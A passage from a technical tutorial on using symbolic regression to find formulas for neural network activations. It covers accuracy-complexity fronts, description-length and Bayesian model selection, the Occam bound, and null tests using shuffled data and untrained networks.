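| Fifth-degree | 15 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 1.70 | 0.45 |

The score rises with every term, so the rule always selects the longest polynomial allowed. The improvement would stop only after one more term, when the loss would be about the rounding error of PySR's default 32-bit numbers. None of these polynomials is what the neuron computes. At x = 3, where the neuron gives 0.14, even the fifth-degree polynomial is off by 0.31.

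If the researcher had allowed sin, the front would have ended at sin(x), with two nodes and no error beyond rounding. The advantage of noise-free data is that an exact formula can make the loss drop suddenly, almost to zero. A steady decline with no such drop suggests that the operators are wrong, an input is missing, or the search has missed the formula.

### Choices that reshape the front

A formula's place on the front depends on how the researcher measures complexity. PySR's *Features and Options* describes counting nodes as the default, which can be changed. Desmond calls the choice of measure largely arbitrary and notes that other programs use the depth of the expression tree or how nonlinear the formula is.

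The formula (x₁ + x₂) + (x₃ + c) has seven nodes and sin(exp(sin(exp(x₁)))) has five, so the second is simpler by node count. But the first has two levels below its top node and the second has four, so the first is simpler by depth. It is also simpler by nonlinearity, since it is a sum. If the nested formula is slightly more accurate, the sum drops off the front when complexity is measured by node count, but both formulas stay on it when complexity is measured by depth.

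Weighting the operators has a similar effect. SymTorch's weight of three for sin and exp raises the nested formula's complexity from 5 to 13 and puts the sum back on the front. In the three-formula example, if the 5-node formula is sin(x₁) + sin(x₂), SymTorch's weights raise its complexity to 9 and lower its score from 2.45 to 0.82. The 3-node formula then has the higher score, 2.30, but the default cut-off would still rule it out.

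Cranmer argues that simplicity is best defined as whatever the user finds easiest to interpret, so a particle physicist might give a low complexity weight to a function that someone who studies fluids would find confusing. This definition is reasonable for formulas meant for human readers, but it gives no reason to think that the network computes the formula people find simplest. A researcher could instead give low weights to operations built into the network, such as ReLU.

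The loss function also affects which formulas are on the front. Suppose one formula is off by 1 on every token, and another of the same size is off by 0.1 on 999 of every 1,000 tokens and by 50 on the other. The first has the lower mean squared error (1 against 2.51), but the second has the lower mean absolute error (0.15 against 1). Only the one with the lower loss can be on the front. Squared error is the natural choice for normally distributed noise of constant size, but activations have no such noise, so the researcher has to decide which errors matter.

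A researcher can easily check how much these choices matter by recomputing the front with two or three complexity measures and losses. Rescoring the final list isn't quite enough, because the search has already discarded formulas that were uncompetitive under the original settings. The researcher should rerun the search with each setting, or at least save the discarded formulas.

### Formulas that the search misses

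A genetic search can also miss the true formula altogether. Desmond describes a test on 100,000 noise-free points from an unknown function of one variable. Exhaustive Symbolic Regression, the program he developed with Bartlett and Ferreira, tries every formula up to a size limit. At seven nodes, its error dropped sharply with the formula

y = 0.3989 × 0.6065^(x²)

The constants are close to 1/√(2π) and 1/√e, which makes the formula the density of the standard normal distribution. With the exact constants, the mean squared error is 3 × 10⁻³³. The genetic program Operon also found the normal density, but in a longer, 11-node form. PySR, DataModeler, FFX and QLattice returned only approximations. They could match the exhaustive search up to five nodes, but beyond that their formulas barely improved.

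The developers of the winning program ran this comparison, and the other programs might have done better with different settings. Still, the target was short, had one input and contained no noise, so this search was easier than most searches over activations. Anyone who looked only at the other four fronts would have concluded that no short exact formula existed.

In Cranmer's own benchmark, PySR had five attempts at each of nine historical laws, with up to an hour on eight cores per attempt. It found seven every time but never found Planck's law of thermal radiation or the Rydberg formula for spectral lines. None of the five other programs tested found either one.

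A search with PySR's current default settings makes about three million changes, fewer than the 7.4 million trees in the running example. SymTorch runs four times as many rounds by default, which helps but doesn't guarantee that the search will try every tree.

An exhaustive search avoids the problem for short formulas. Desmond gives about 200 CPU-hours as typical for a limit of ten nodes, and the time grows exponentially with size. The running example, with a limit of nine nodes, is probably feasible once the duplicate trees are removed. Even then, the optimiser can miss the best constants for a formula, and the search doesn't test formulas that use other operators or exceed the size limit.

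### Repeating the search

When an exhaustive search would take too much computation, repeating the genetic search gives some idea of how often it fails. If one run has a 10% chance of finding a formula, 20 runs will all miss it about 12% of the time, and 50 runs about 0.5% of the time. A few failures prove little, because even a program that succeeds 45% of the time fails five times in a row about once in 20 tries.

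Runs can differ considerably even when every run looks accurate. *Symbolic Density Estimators for Unnormalized Distributions* (2026) reports 20 runs of PySR, each with a different seed, on a normalizing flow, a network that learns a probability distribution. R² was above 0.996 in seven runs, between 0.994 and 0.996 in eight, and below 0.994 in five. Squared error varied more, from under 0.10 in the best seven runs to over 0.15 in the worst five.

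Two runs of a search can have the same R² and the same number of nodes and still return different equations. *Symbolic Regression via Latent Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports standard deviations for R² and complexity over ten trials with different seeds and data splits. These are useful for judging a program's reliability, but they don't show whether the trials found the same formula.

Counting how often each formula recurs is more informative. *Modeling the Optical Properties of Biological Structures using Symbolic Regression* (2025) measures this with "presence", the number of runs that found a formula, and "occurrence", that formula's share of all the acceptable formulas found. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026) used recurrence over 25 PySR runs as a tie-breaker when accuracy and complexity left several candidates.

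Before counting, the researcher has to recognise the same formula in different forms. One way is to replace every fitted constant with c, multiply out brackets, and put the terms in a standard order, so that x₂ + 0.5 × x₁ and 0.49 × x₁ + x₂ both become c × x₁ + x₂. The researcher also has to compare the fitted constants separately, because a coefficient that changes from 0.5 to −3 between runs is a bad sign even if the form stays the same. Cranmer found that automatic equality checks with SymPy, a computer algebra program, were often wrong, and checked his results by eye.

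Comparing the formulas' outputs is faster but can merge different formulas. Aldeia (2025), in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, simplifies formulas by grouping expressions with nearly the same predictions. On data between −0.3 and 0.3, a loose enough tolerance would put x and sin(x) in the same group. When counting formulas, it's better to compare outputs over a much wider range than the sample covers.

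Counting how often each term appears across runs can reveal agreement that counting whole formulas hides. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) tested a search guided by a language model on a simulation of lung cancer treatment with known equations. Of 25 runs with different seeds, 12 recovered all six true terms almost exactly. The other 13 replaced the growth term x × log(x) with approximations built from √x and log(x). All 25 runs found the main interactions between treatments, but the form of the growth term varied, so that term needs further testing.

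A formula that recurs across many seeds can still be spurious. If a chance fit is the best formula on a particular sample, a good search will find it with every seed. Changing the seed tests the search, but testing whether the result depends on the sample requires changing the documents. An approximation that holds only over a narrow range can pass both tests if all the documents cover that range.

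The documents should also differ as much as possible between runs. If each run uses a random 30 of the 40 documents in the running example, any two runs share an average of 22.5 documents, so some of their agreement comes from the shared data. Since collecting activations takes little compute, it is better to collect five separate sets of documents and run 20 seeds on each. The researcher should record the PySR settings as well as the seed, because a run is repeatable only if the seed is fixed, parallel processing is off and deterministic mode is on.

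### Plotting and reporting the front

The researcher should then recompute each formula's loss on the documents set aside for choosing a formula, without refitting its constants. Both this loss and the loss on the search documents should be plotted against complexity. If the two curves separate, the longer formulas are fitting chance patterns in the search documents. The final test documents should be left out of this plot.

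With noise-free activations, the loss curves for the old and new documents may never separate. The polynomials for sin(x) would improve on the new documents as they did on the old ones, provided x stayed between −1 and 1. A third curve, for inputs outside the sampled range, would reveal the polynomials' errors. Plotting a separate front for each seed and set of documents also helps, because a large drop in loss that appears in only some runs shows that the other runs missed something.

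Researchers should publish the whole front, including the formulas they didn't choose. For each formula, they should report its complexity, its loss on the search documents and on the held-out documents, and the number of runs that found it. They should also report the complexity measure, the operator weights, the loss function and the rule they used to choose a formula. A reader who prefers a different trade-off between accuracy and complexity can then pick another formula without repeating the search.

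*Probabilistic Symbolic Regression for Equation Discovery via Operator-Induced and Regularized Symbolic Forests* (Roy, Dey and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that assigns probabilities to formulas and returns several well-supported ones, because different formulas can make nearly identical predictions over the observed range. The probabilities depend on assumptions about noise and about which formulas are plausible beforehand, and the noise assumption fits activations poorly. Returning several formulas is still useful for activations, because the inputs where their predictions differ are the ones to test next.

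## Choosing one formula by description length or an information criterion

To choose one formula from the front, a researcher has to decide how much accuracy an extra node must add. PySR's score compares neighbouring formulas but doesn't set this threshold. The methods below measure misfit and complexity in the same unit, add them, and select the formula with the lowest total.

The unit comes from probability. The likelihood of a formula is the probability it gives to the recorded activations, under some assumption about its errors. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and we estimate their variance from the data, the negative logarithm of the likelihood is

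misfit = (n/2) × ln(s²) + a term that is the same for every formula

where s² is the mean squared error and n the number of independent samples. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Halving the squared error on 2,000 independent tokens saves 693 nats.

### What AIC and BIC leave out

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) add a charge for each of the p constants that the optimiser fits. Textbooks usually print twice these values:

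AIC/2 = misfit + p

BIC/2 = misfit + (p/2) × ln(n)

With 2,000 samples, each constant adds 1 nat to the penalty under AIC and 3.8 nats under BIC. Neither criterion penalizes a formula's structure. Bartlett and colleagues object that two formulas with the same number of constants get the same penalty, regardless of which operators they use or how often. In the running example, about 2.9 million of the 7.4 million trees contain no constants, so they get no penalty.

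Suppose a neuron is unrelated to all three inputs, so the right formula is a single constant, c. The search also tries c + c × f, where f is any of the 1,731 trees with up to five nodes and no constants of their own. Even if only a quarter of these trees are distinct, the best should lower the misfit by about 5 nats by chance, provided they behave independently. That is more than either criterion's penalty for the extra constant, so both will usually select a useless formula over the right one.

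### Description length, term by term

Imagine sending the activations to someone who already has the inputs. You could send a formula, then its constants, then the errors it leaves. The minimum description length principle selects the formula that makes the whole message shortest. In Exhaustive Symbolic Regression the length is

description length = misfit + k × ln(b) + Σ ln(cⱼ) + Σ [ln(|θᵢ|/Δᵢ) + ln(2)]

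The misfit is the cost of sending the errors, because the best code spends −ln(P) nats on an outcome with probability P.

The term k × ln(b) is the description length of a formula's structure. The formula has k nodes, and naming one of b symbols at each node takes ln(b) nats. Bartlett and colleagues let b be the number of distinct symbols in the formula itself. The formula θ × x × x has five nodes and three distinct symbols, so its structure takes 5 × ln(3) = 5.5 nats. Strictly, the receiver would also need to know which three symbols to expect, but k × ln(b) doesn't include that information. For the running example, it is simpler to set b to nine, the number of available symbols, which gives ln(9) = 2.2 nats per node.

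The cⱼ are whole numbers that appear when the program simplifies a formula, such as the 2 when it rewrites x + x as 2x.

The last sum pays for the fitted constants. Sending a constant θ exactly would take infinitely many digits, so the sender rounds it to a grid with spacing Δ. That takes ln(|θ|/Δ) nats, plus ln(2) for the sign. A coarse grid is cheap but makes the formula fit worse. How much worse depends on the Fisher information, I, which measures how sharply the misfit rises as the constant moves away from its best value. Rounding adds IΔ²/24 nats of misfit on average. The total is smallest when

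Δ = √(12/I)

For example, suppose a formula contains c × x₁ with c = 0.8, x₁ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the errors have variance 0.1. With 2,000 samples, the Fisher information I is 2,000/0.1 = 20,000 and the best grid spacing is about 0.024. That puts c about 33 steps from 0, so encoding it takes about 4.2 nats, including its sign. Because I is proportional to the number of samples n, this length grows as ½ ln(n), like the BIC penalty for each constant, but it is also larger for constants that need more precision. Bartlett and colleagues set a constant to zero if it is smaller than its grid spacing.

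These criteria don't protect against the spike described earlier, where one token accounts for 90% of a neuron's variation and c × 1/(x₁ + c) fits it. The formula's constants need many digits, which might add 30 nats to the description length, but cutting the squared error by 90% on 2,000 tokens saves 2,303 nats. Most of that saving comes from assuming normal errors, which makes one huge value almost impossible. The saving would be far smaller with an error distribution that allows rare large values.

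### The prior over formulas

Bayes' theorem leads to nearly the same total. The posterior probability of a formula is proportional to its prior probability, held before seeing the data, times the average likelihood over all values of its constants. If the likelihood has a single, roughly bell-shaped peak, that average depends on the height and width of the peak, which the misfit and the Fisher information already describe. Desmond shows that the two methods are then effectively equivalent, as long as the prior satisfies

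−ln P(formula) = k × ln(b) + Σ ln(cⱼ)

With b = 9, this prior is the probability of producing a formula by drawing each symbol at random from the nine and stopping when no branch is left open. A particular tree with k nodes has probability 1/9ᵏ, and these probabilities add up to exactly 1 over all possible trees. Each extra node divides a formula's prior probability by nine. If two formulas differ by d nats, one is eᵈ times as probable as the other.

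BIC comes from the same approximation with more terms dropped, including the prior on the constants. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023), in *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, argue that dropping this prior isn't safe. Widening the assumed range of each constant from between −1 and 1 to between −1,000 and 1,000 lowers every formula's score by 6.9 nats per constant, which can change the ranking without changing any of the fits.

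### How much accuracy four nodes must add

In the running example, going from sin(c × x₁) to sin(c × x₁) + x₂ × x₃ adds four nodes and no constants. The extra structure costs 4 × ln(9) = 8.8 nats. To repay it, the new term has to reduce the residual variance by a fraction of at least

1 − e^(−2 × 8.8/n)

which is 0.9% with 2,000 independent samples and 36% with 40. Adding c × x₂ instead also takes four nodes, but brings a constant that costs about another ½ ln(n).

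| Effective sample size | + x₂ × x₃, description length | + c × x₂, description length | + c × x₂, BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| 127 | 13% | 16% | 4% |
| 40 | 36% | 41% | 9% |

BIC would accept the added term x₂ × x₃ for any improvement in fit. The middle row is the earlier estimate for 50 tokens from each of 40 documents. A researcher who enters 2,000 for n when the tokens carry only as much information as 127 independent ones will overstate every reduction in misfit by a factor of about 16, and will accept terms that the data don't support.

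### Activations without noise

All these criteria were designed for noisy data. Bartlett and colleagues ranked formulas by squared error instead of description length on their own noise-free benchmark because "without uncertainties there is no likelihood".

Selecting by description length, like selecting by PySR's score, leads to ever longer formulas when noise-free activations are unlimited, unless an exact formula is among the candidates. Polynomials that approximate sin(x) between −1 and 1 are an example. Going from the cubic to the fifth-degree polynomial adds six nodes and a constant, and the other two constants need more digits. With four symbols to choose from, these changes add about 30 nats to the description of the formula. The squared error falls by a factor of 30,000, which shortens the description of the data by about 10,000 nats for 2,000 samples and still by about 200 nats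 for 40.

The researcher has to state an error tolerance, and the choice of formula can depend on how the tolerance enters the calculation. If the researcher treats a tolerance of 0.01 as the standard deviation of measurement noise, the cubic's misfit on 2,000 samples is only 0.9 nats above that of a perfect formula, which is too little to justify the extra length of the fifth-degree polynomial. But on 200,000 samples the difference is 90 nats, and the longer polynomial wins again. It's safer to count any error below 0.01 as zero. The cubic is never off by more than about 0.001 in this range, so it then beats the fifth-degree polynomial however many samples there are.

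An error tolerance keeps the formula short but doesn't make it correct outside the sampled range. A sensible tolerance is the largest activation error that leaves the network's output nearly unchanged, and the researcher should set it before the search.

### The Occam bound

Description length also gives a guarantee that needs no assumption about noise. A formula scores 0 on a token if it is within the tolerance and 1 if it misses. Its miss rate on the search data tends to be lower than its true miss rate, because the search chose it to fit those data. The Occam bound limits the size of this gap.

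For one formula fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, says that the true miss rate exceeds the observed one by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). Let L be the length of the formula in nats, including its constants but not its errors. Allow that formula a failure probability of δ × e^(−L), and solve for t:

δ × e^(−L) = e^(−2nt²)

t = √((L + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

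The weights e^(−L) add up to at most 1 over all formulas, so the failure probabilities add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true miss rate of every formula, including the one the search returns, is below its observed miss rate plus its own t.

This is a Bonferroni correction that divides δ unequally among the candidates. The ordinary correction gives each of the M candidates an equal share, which amounts to setting L = ln(M) for all of them, or 15.8 in the running example. In the weighted version, a formula without constants has L = 2.2k, so the threshold is milder than the ordinary one for formulas with up to seven nodes and stricter for those with eight or nine.

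The formula sin(c × x₁) + x₂ × x₃, with its constant stored in ten bits, has description length L = 24.5. For δ = 0.05 and 2,000 independent tokens, t is 0.083. If the formula misses on 5% of the search tokens, its true miss rate is below 13.3% with 95% confidence. If the tokens come from 40 documents, the documents are the independent samples, each scored by its own miss rate, so t rises to 0.59 and the bound is nearly useless. If the formula is fixed beforehand and tested on 2,000 new independent tokens, the bound no longer depends on L and t is only 0.027, so a fresh test set is still better where one is available.

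The bound covers only tokens drawn from the same source as the sample. It also requires the formulas' weights to sum to at most 1. The version of description length that counts only the symbols within the formula breaks this rule, because it gives every one-node formula a length of zero and therefore a weight of 1.

### When a simpler formula beats the accepted law

Bartlett and colleagues tested their criterion on the expansion of the universe. They used 32 measurements of the expansion rate H from cosmic chronometers, galaxies whose ageing stars serve as clocks. The input x is 1 plus the redshift, the fraction by which light has stretched on its way to us. The accepted law, the Friedmann equation, makes H² the sum of a constant for dark energy and a term in x³ for matter. These are the lengths in nats:

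| Formula for H² | Misfit | Structure | Constants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₀ × x² | 8.36 | 5.49 | 2.53 | 16.39 |
| θ₀ + θ₁ × x³ | 7.28 | 12.48 | 3.76 | 23.51 |

The Friedmann equation fits slightly better than the winning formula, but its description length is 7.12 nats longer, mostly because its structure takes more nats to encode. Desmond converts this difference into a probability ratio of 1,240 and counts 38 formulas that rank above the Friedmann equation. On 1,590 supernovae, θ₀ × xˣ won by 4.91 nats.

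Few cosmologists would abandon the Friedmann equation over this result, and Desmond thinks doing so would be premature. Most of the supernovae have redshifts below 1, where xˣ and the Friedmann equation nearly coincide. If both have the same value of H² today and matter makes up 31.5% of the present energy, they differ by about 5% at a redshift of 0.5. At a redshift of 2, xˣ is about three times as large. The winning formula is a good approximation only over a limited range, and the short description of its structure improved its score.

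Bartlett and colleagues also generated artificial measurements from the Friedmann equation, with errors of 20%, similar to those in the real data. They needed about 1,000 measurements for the equation to have the shortest description. With errors of 5% or less, ten were enough. In *Constraining dark matter halo profiles with symbolic regression*, Martín, Yasin and colleagues (2025) recovered the law behind simulated galaxy clusters at 5% error but got a simpler formula at 20%. So when measurements are too few or too noisy, description length can't be used to determine which law is true.

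### Priors learned from published formulas

The prior can also choose something that no expert would consider. Cosmic inflation is a burst of expansion just after the Big Bang, and theories of it differ in a function V(φ), the potential energy of the field that drove it. *Optimal Inflationary Potentials* (2023) searches for V with only three measured numbers as data. With two different sets of operators, the shortest description was

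V = exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ))))

This formula has no constants. It has six nodes (using 1/x for the minus sign) and three distinct symbols, so encoding its structure takes 6 × ln(3) = 6.6 nats. The less extreme formula, θ₀ × exp(−exp(φ)), has five nodes and four distinct symbols, so its structure takes 6.9 nats, and encoding θ₀ takes more. Counting all ten symbols in the smaller operator set, instead of only those each formula uses, would reverse the order on structure, with 13.8 nats for the first formula and 11.5 for the second. When the data are this weak, the choice of which symbols to count can greatly affect the comparison.

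One remedy is to learn the prior from published formulas. Bartlett and colleagues use a simple language model to estimate how probable each symbol is given the symbols above it in the tree. A structural prior based on counts can't distinguish sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) from sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)), because both have five nodes and the same symbols. If a sequence never occurs in the training formulas, the language model falls back on a shorter one, so new formulas are still possible.

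For inflation, the training set was 45 or 58 published potentials, depending on the operator set. The selected formula changed to θ₀ × (θ₁ + (ln φ)²) with one set of operators and θ₀ × φ^(θ₁/φ) with the other. The first looks like something a theorist might write, but the second is still an odd nested expression unlike anything in the training set. For the supernova data, a prior trained on 161 scientific equations removed xˣ from the top four and moved the Friedmann equation up to fourth, although that equation was not in the training set.

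On standard test functions, the learned prior helped with a saturating exponential, which resembles many scientific formulas, but did worse than the plain structural prior on √x. It often ranked xᶿ above √x, probably because general powers are more common than square roots in the training equations. *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in symbolic regression, notes that these tests only ranked formulas from a limited, fully enumerated set, and calls for more experiments.

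It isn't clear what such a prior could be trained on for activations. Physics equations are plentiful, but physicists selected them for usefulness, which is a very different process from training a network. Published formulas for parts of networks would be closer to the target, but there are few of them, and they overrepresent the neurons that people managed to understand. If some are spurious, a prior trained on them will favour more of the same kind. Researchers could build any number of networks by hand to follow known formulas, but people would have chosen those formulas, and training may not produce anything like them.

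The architecture looks like a better starting point. A researcher knows that a layer computes weighted sums and ReLUs, or products and exponentials in attention, and can give those symbols shorter codes without any training formulas. But a trained layer may combine hundreds of ReLUs to approximate a sine, and the sine is then the more useful description.

A poor prior matters less as data accumulate. If the prior wrongly penalizes the true formula by 20 nats, a 2% lower residual variance offsets the penalty with 2,000 independent samples, but with 40 samples the variance would have to be 63% lower.

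### Noise that hides the formula

If the data are noisy enough, the true formula can't be recovered even with a reasonable prior. In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022) generated data from known formulas, added noise, and sampled many candidate formulas in proportion to their posterior probability. They counted the true formula as learnable from a data set if no sampled formula had a shorter description.

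In a test of one formula with two inputs and 100 data points, the true formula was always chosen when the standard deviation of the noise was below about 0.6. Above 2 it was almost never chosen, and at still higher noise nearly all the sampled formulas were trivial, such as a single constant. The transition was abrupt, and near it the chosen formula predicted new data worse than the noise alone would explain. At lower and higher noise, its predictions were about as good as possible.

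Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues estimate the transition by finding the noise at which the true formula and a constant have equal description lengths. Suppose the true formula has one constant and its structure costs Δ nats more than the trivial formula's. It has the shorter description only if its R² is above

1 − e^(−2Δ/n)

For the eight-node formula in the running example, Δ is 7 × ln(9) = 15.4 nats. The R² threshold is 0.015 with 2,000 independent samples, 0.22 with 127 and 0.54 with 40. These thresholds are close to the best R² values that chance alone produces (0.016, 0.22 and 0.55), because 15.4 is close to the natural logarithm of 7.4 million.

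They write that beyond this threshold, no method can identify the true formula from the data alone. The threshold depends on the prior, since someone who had predicted this exact formula beforehand would give it a much smaller Δ. But the threshold is optimistic, because a third formula may overtake the true one before the constant does. With enough data, though, the true formula is learnable at any fixed noise level.

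Activations have no measurement noise, but an input missing from the candidate list can have the same effect. Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ account for 10% of a neuron's variation through that eight-node formula, and the rest comes from unlisted inputs unrelated to these three. With an effective sample size of 127, a constant gives a shorter description than the true formula, so the search should return the constant. The true formula gives the shorter description only after about 290 independent tokens, or more if other formulas compete with it.

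## Rerunning the search on shuffled data and untrained networks

The estimates of chance fits above depend on assumptions about independent candidates, well-behaved activations and the effective sample size. A null run measures chance fits without these assumptions. The researcher removes the relation of interest from the data, repeats the whole search, and records how good the resulting formula is.

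*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a test like this. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

### From null runs to a p-value

The researcher first chooses a number T that measures how good a result is, such as the R² of the formula that the selection rule picks. They run the pipeline once on the real data and B times on null data. Then

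p = (1 + number of null runs with T at least as high as the real run's) / (1 + B)

The added ones count the real run. If the real data contain nothing that the null data lack, the real run is one of B + 1 similar runs, and its chance of scoring highest is 1/(B + 1). So 99 null runs can't give a p-value below 0.01, however well the formula fits, and 19 can't give one below 0.05. The test is valid for any B, but a larger B allows smaller p-values.

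Each null run has to repeat every choice the researcher made on the real data. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for gravitational force in a transformer trained on planetary orbits and reported the highest R² over all layers. A null run for that result would also have to search every layer and keep the highest R². It would also have to use the same number of seeds, because trying 20 seeds on the real data and only one on each null data set would favour the real data.

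Fitting a direction also raises the R² expected by chance. Liu and colleagues also looked for a direction that tracks a planet's position in an earlier network's embeddings, the vectors that represent its 7,000 position tokens. They found an R² of 0.86 and put the value before training at about 0. But each vector has 768 numbers, so a direction fitted to random vectors should reach an R² of about 768/7,000 = 0.11 on the tokens used for the fit. That is still far below 0.86, but a null run would have supplied the right baseline.

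### Comparing the fronts

A null run returns an accuracy-complexity front, which the researcher can compare with the real one at each complexity. In the running example, suppose that all three inputs are constant within each document. The second column below is an invented result for the real data. The other columns give the R² expected from null runs that shuffle the activations in two ways, calculated with the earlier estimate of chance fits.

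| Nodes | Real data | Tokens shuffled | Whole documents shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.006 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.009 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 0.16 | 0.011 | 0.17 |

The real front easily beats shuffled tokens at every size, and 99 null runs of that kind would almost certainly give p = 0.01. But it doesn't beat shuffled documents at any size, and shuffled documents are the right comparison here, for reasons given below.

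Comparing the fronts at five sizes gives the real data five chances to come out ahead by luck. The researcher should therefore choose one size in advance, or cover all sizes at once by defining T as the negative of the description length of the best formula on the front, so that higher is better.

A low p-value doesn't mean the formula is the only good one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then tested every possible subnetwork and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each had more than 500 consistent interpretations as logic gates. Any of these explanations could pass a null run, which tests whether an equally good explanation turns up when there is nothing to explain.

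### The cost in search time

If one search takes ten minutes, 99 null runs take 16.5 hours on one machine. That is practical for a single search, but the earlier plan, with 50 neurons in each of 12 layers and four versions of each target, requires 2,400 searches. Repeating them all 99 times would take about four and a half years.

If T is the highest R² over all 2,400 searches, nineteen repeats would be enough for the best formula in the whole plan to reach a p-value of 0.05, and they would take 317 days. Using the highest R² also corrects for the number of searches, while a Bonferroni correction on separate p-values would need at least 47,999 null runs for each search. However, one neuron with a few huge activations can produce the highest R² in every null run, which hides good formulas for the other neurons.

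Shortening the searches saves time and keeps the test valid, as long as the real run has the same limit as the null runs. A researcher can also stop early when the result is clearly poor. If five of the first ten null runs do as well as the real one, the p-value after 99 null runs can't be below 0.06.

The approach that needs the least compute is to fix one formula, collect new documents, and shuffle only those. The search isn't repeated, so each null run takes a fraction of a second and 9,999 of them are easy to do. Full null searches are therefore most useful when new data are hard to get, as with a network trained on a small, fixed set of prompts. *The Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work from its recommendations, so a researcher can reasonably scan many neurons without null runs and test only the formulas they intend to publish. But if they test those formulas on the documents they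 scanned, the null runs have to repeat the scan.

### What to shuffle

Shuffling the activations over all 2,000 tokens breaks every link between inputs and activation, but it also breaks the similarity between tokens in the same document. The shuffled data then behave like 2,000 independent tokens, while the real data, with ρ = 0.3, may carry only as much information as 127 independent tokens. Real data will therefore usually score better than shuffled data even when the inputs and activation are unrelated, as in the table above.

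Shuffling whole documents preserves the slow variation within each one. If each document has 50 activations, for example, the researcher keeps all 50 in their original order and pairs them with the inputs from another document, which also stay in order. Slow variation can then produce a chance fit as easily as it does in the real data. Documents of different lengths need to be trimmed to match first. The test also needs enough documents, since four allow only 24 arrangements, including the original.

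Keeping the order also preserves any pattern that depends on position. Earlier, the formula 100 × exp(−10 × x₁) reached an R² of 0.995 on one neuron just by picking out first tokens. After a document shuffle, first tokens still line up with first tokens, so the search finds the same formula with the same R², and the p-value is close to 1. This helps a researcher check whether the neuron does anything besides detect first tokens, but the high p-value does not mean that the formula is a chance fit.

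Data can also be dependent across documents, because a word like "the" appears in all of them, often with similar inputs and activations. A document shuffle breaks this repetition, so a spurious formula can still fit the real data better than any formula fits the shuffled data. Hewitt and Liang addressed a similar problem for probes in 2019 using control tasks. They gave each word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising words, so they judged probes by how much better they did on the real task than on the control task. For a formula search, a researcher could give each word the average activation of another word picked at random, then rerun the search.

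For simulated trajectories, the researcher can do the equivalent of a document shuffle by pairing the inputs from one run with the activations from another. If there is only one run, the researcher can shift the activations in time by a random number of steps and move the end of the series to the beginning. The shift has to be longer than the autocorrelation lasts, or some of the real relation remains. With 2,000 steps and a minimum shift of 100 in either direction, there are about 1,800 possible shifts, but neighbouring shifts give nearly the same data, so together they provide far fewer than 1,800 independent null runs.

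Time shifts also assume that the series behaves the same way throughout. A random walk ends far from where it began, so joining its end to its beginning creates a jump that the real data don't have, and the p-value is no longer reliable. Pairing separate runs still works for random walks if the runs are independent.

### Gaussian activations and rotated channels

A researcher can also generate null data by drawing the inputs and the activation together from a normal distribution with the same means, variances and covariances as the real data. This preserves linear relations, which the covariances fully describe, but removes curves and products. Suppose a neuron computes x₁² and x₁ is spread evenly between 1 and 2. A straight line has an R² of 0.993 on both the real and the null data, but a curved formula can reach 1 only on the real data. A higher score on the real data than on the null data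 is therefore evidence for the curvature.

The weakness of this Gaussian null is that normal distributions produce almost no extreme values. Shuffled activations keep any huge value that c × 1/(x₁ + c) could fit with a spike, so a search on them can find the same spike as the real search. Gaussian data contain no such value, so a spike fitted to the real activations would look like a discovery.

To test whether the residual stream's axes are privileged, a researcher can also run the search on the same number of randomly rotated channels. If the formulas for the rotated channels are as short and accurate as those for the original channels, there is no reason to treat the original axes as meaningful. Besides rerunning the search, this test requires only a matrix multiplication.

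### Why a formula can fit an untrained network

Shuffled data can show that a relation exists but not where it came from, so a researcher can also run the pipeline on a network with the same architecture and random weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) made this idea well known. In it, Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the parts of an image a network relies on. When they randomised the network's weights, some of the highlighted images still looked plausible.

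An untrained network computes a real function of its inputs. Suppose an untrained channel computes 0.3x₁ − 0.8x₂ and the trained channel computes x₁ × x₂. The search returns c × x₁ + c × x₂ for the untrained channel. Both channels' formulas are correct and have an R² of 1. Every null run then does as well as the real one, so p is 1 even though the trained channel's formula is correct.

So beating this null shows that training produced the relation. A formula that fails to beat it may still be correct, because the network may have had the relation before training, or the score may not distinguish learned relations from unlearned ones. Comparing fronts helps distinguish the two channels in this example. At three nodes, the trained channel's formula has an R² of 1, but the best formula for the untrained channel, c × x₂, reaches only 0.88 if the inputs are independent with equal variance.

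If a formula was found by searching the trained network, each untrained network needs its own search. Fitting the trained network's formula to a hundred untrained networks proves little. It will usually fit them badly, but a formula found by searching any one untrained network would also fit that network better than the other 99. If the researcher chose the formula before looking at the network, for instance because the task suggests it, fitting it directly to the untrained networks is a fair test. Each search should cover the whole layer, because neuron 57 in one network has no counterpart in another.

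There are several ways to randomise a network, and they test different things:

- Random weights everywhere show how much the architecture and the input text can produce without training.
- Random weights in every layer except the embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words, show what the later layers add.
- Random weights only in the layer under study show whether its own weights matter or the relation was already present in its inputs.
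- Partly trained copies of the network show when the relation appeared.

### What untrained networks score in practice

*The Dead Salmons* reports three experiments with linear probes, each using 100 randomised networks for comparison. In the first, probes on BERT predicted whether film reviews were favourable, using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised networks. The gap between trained and randomised networks grew in later layers.

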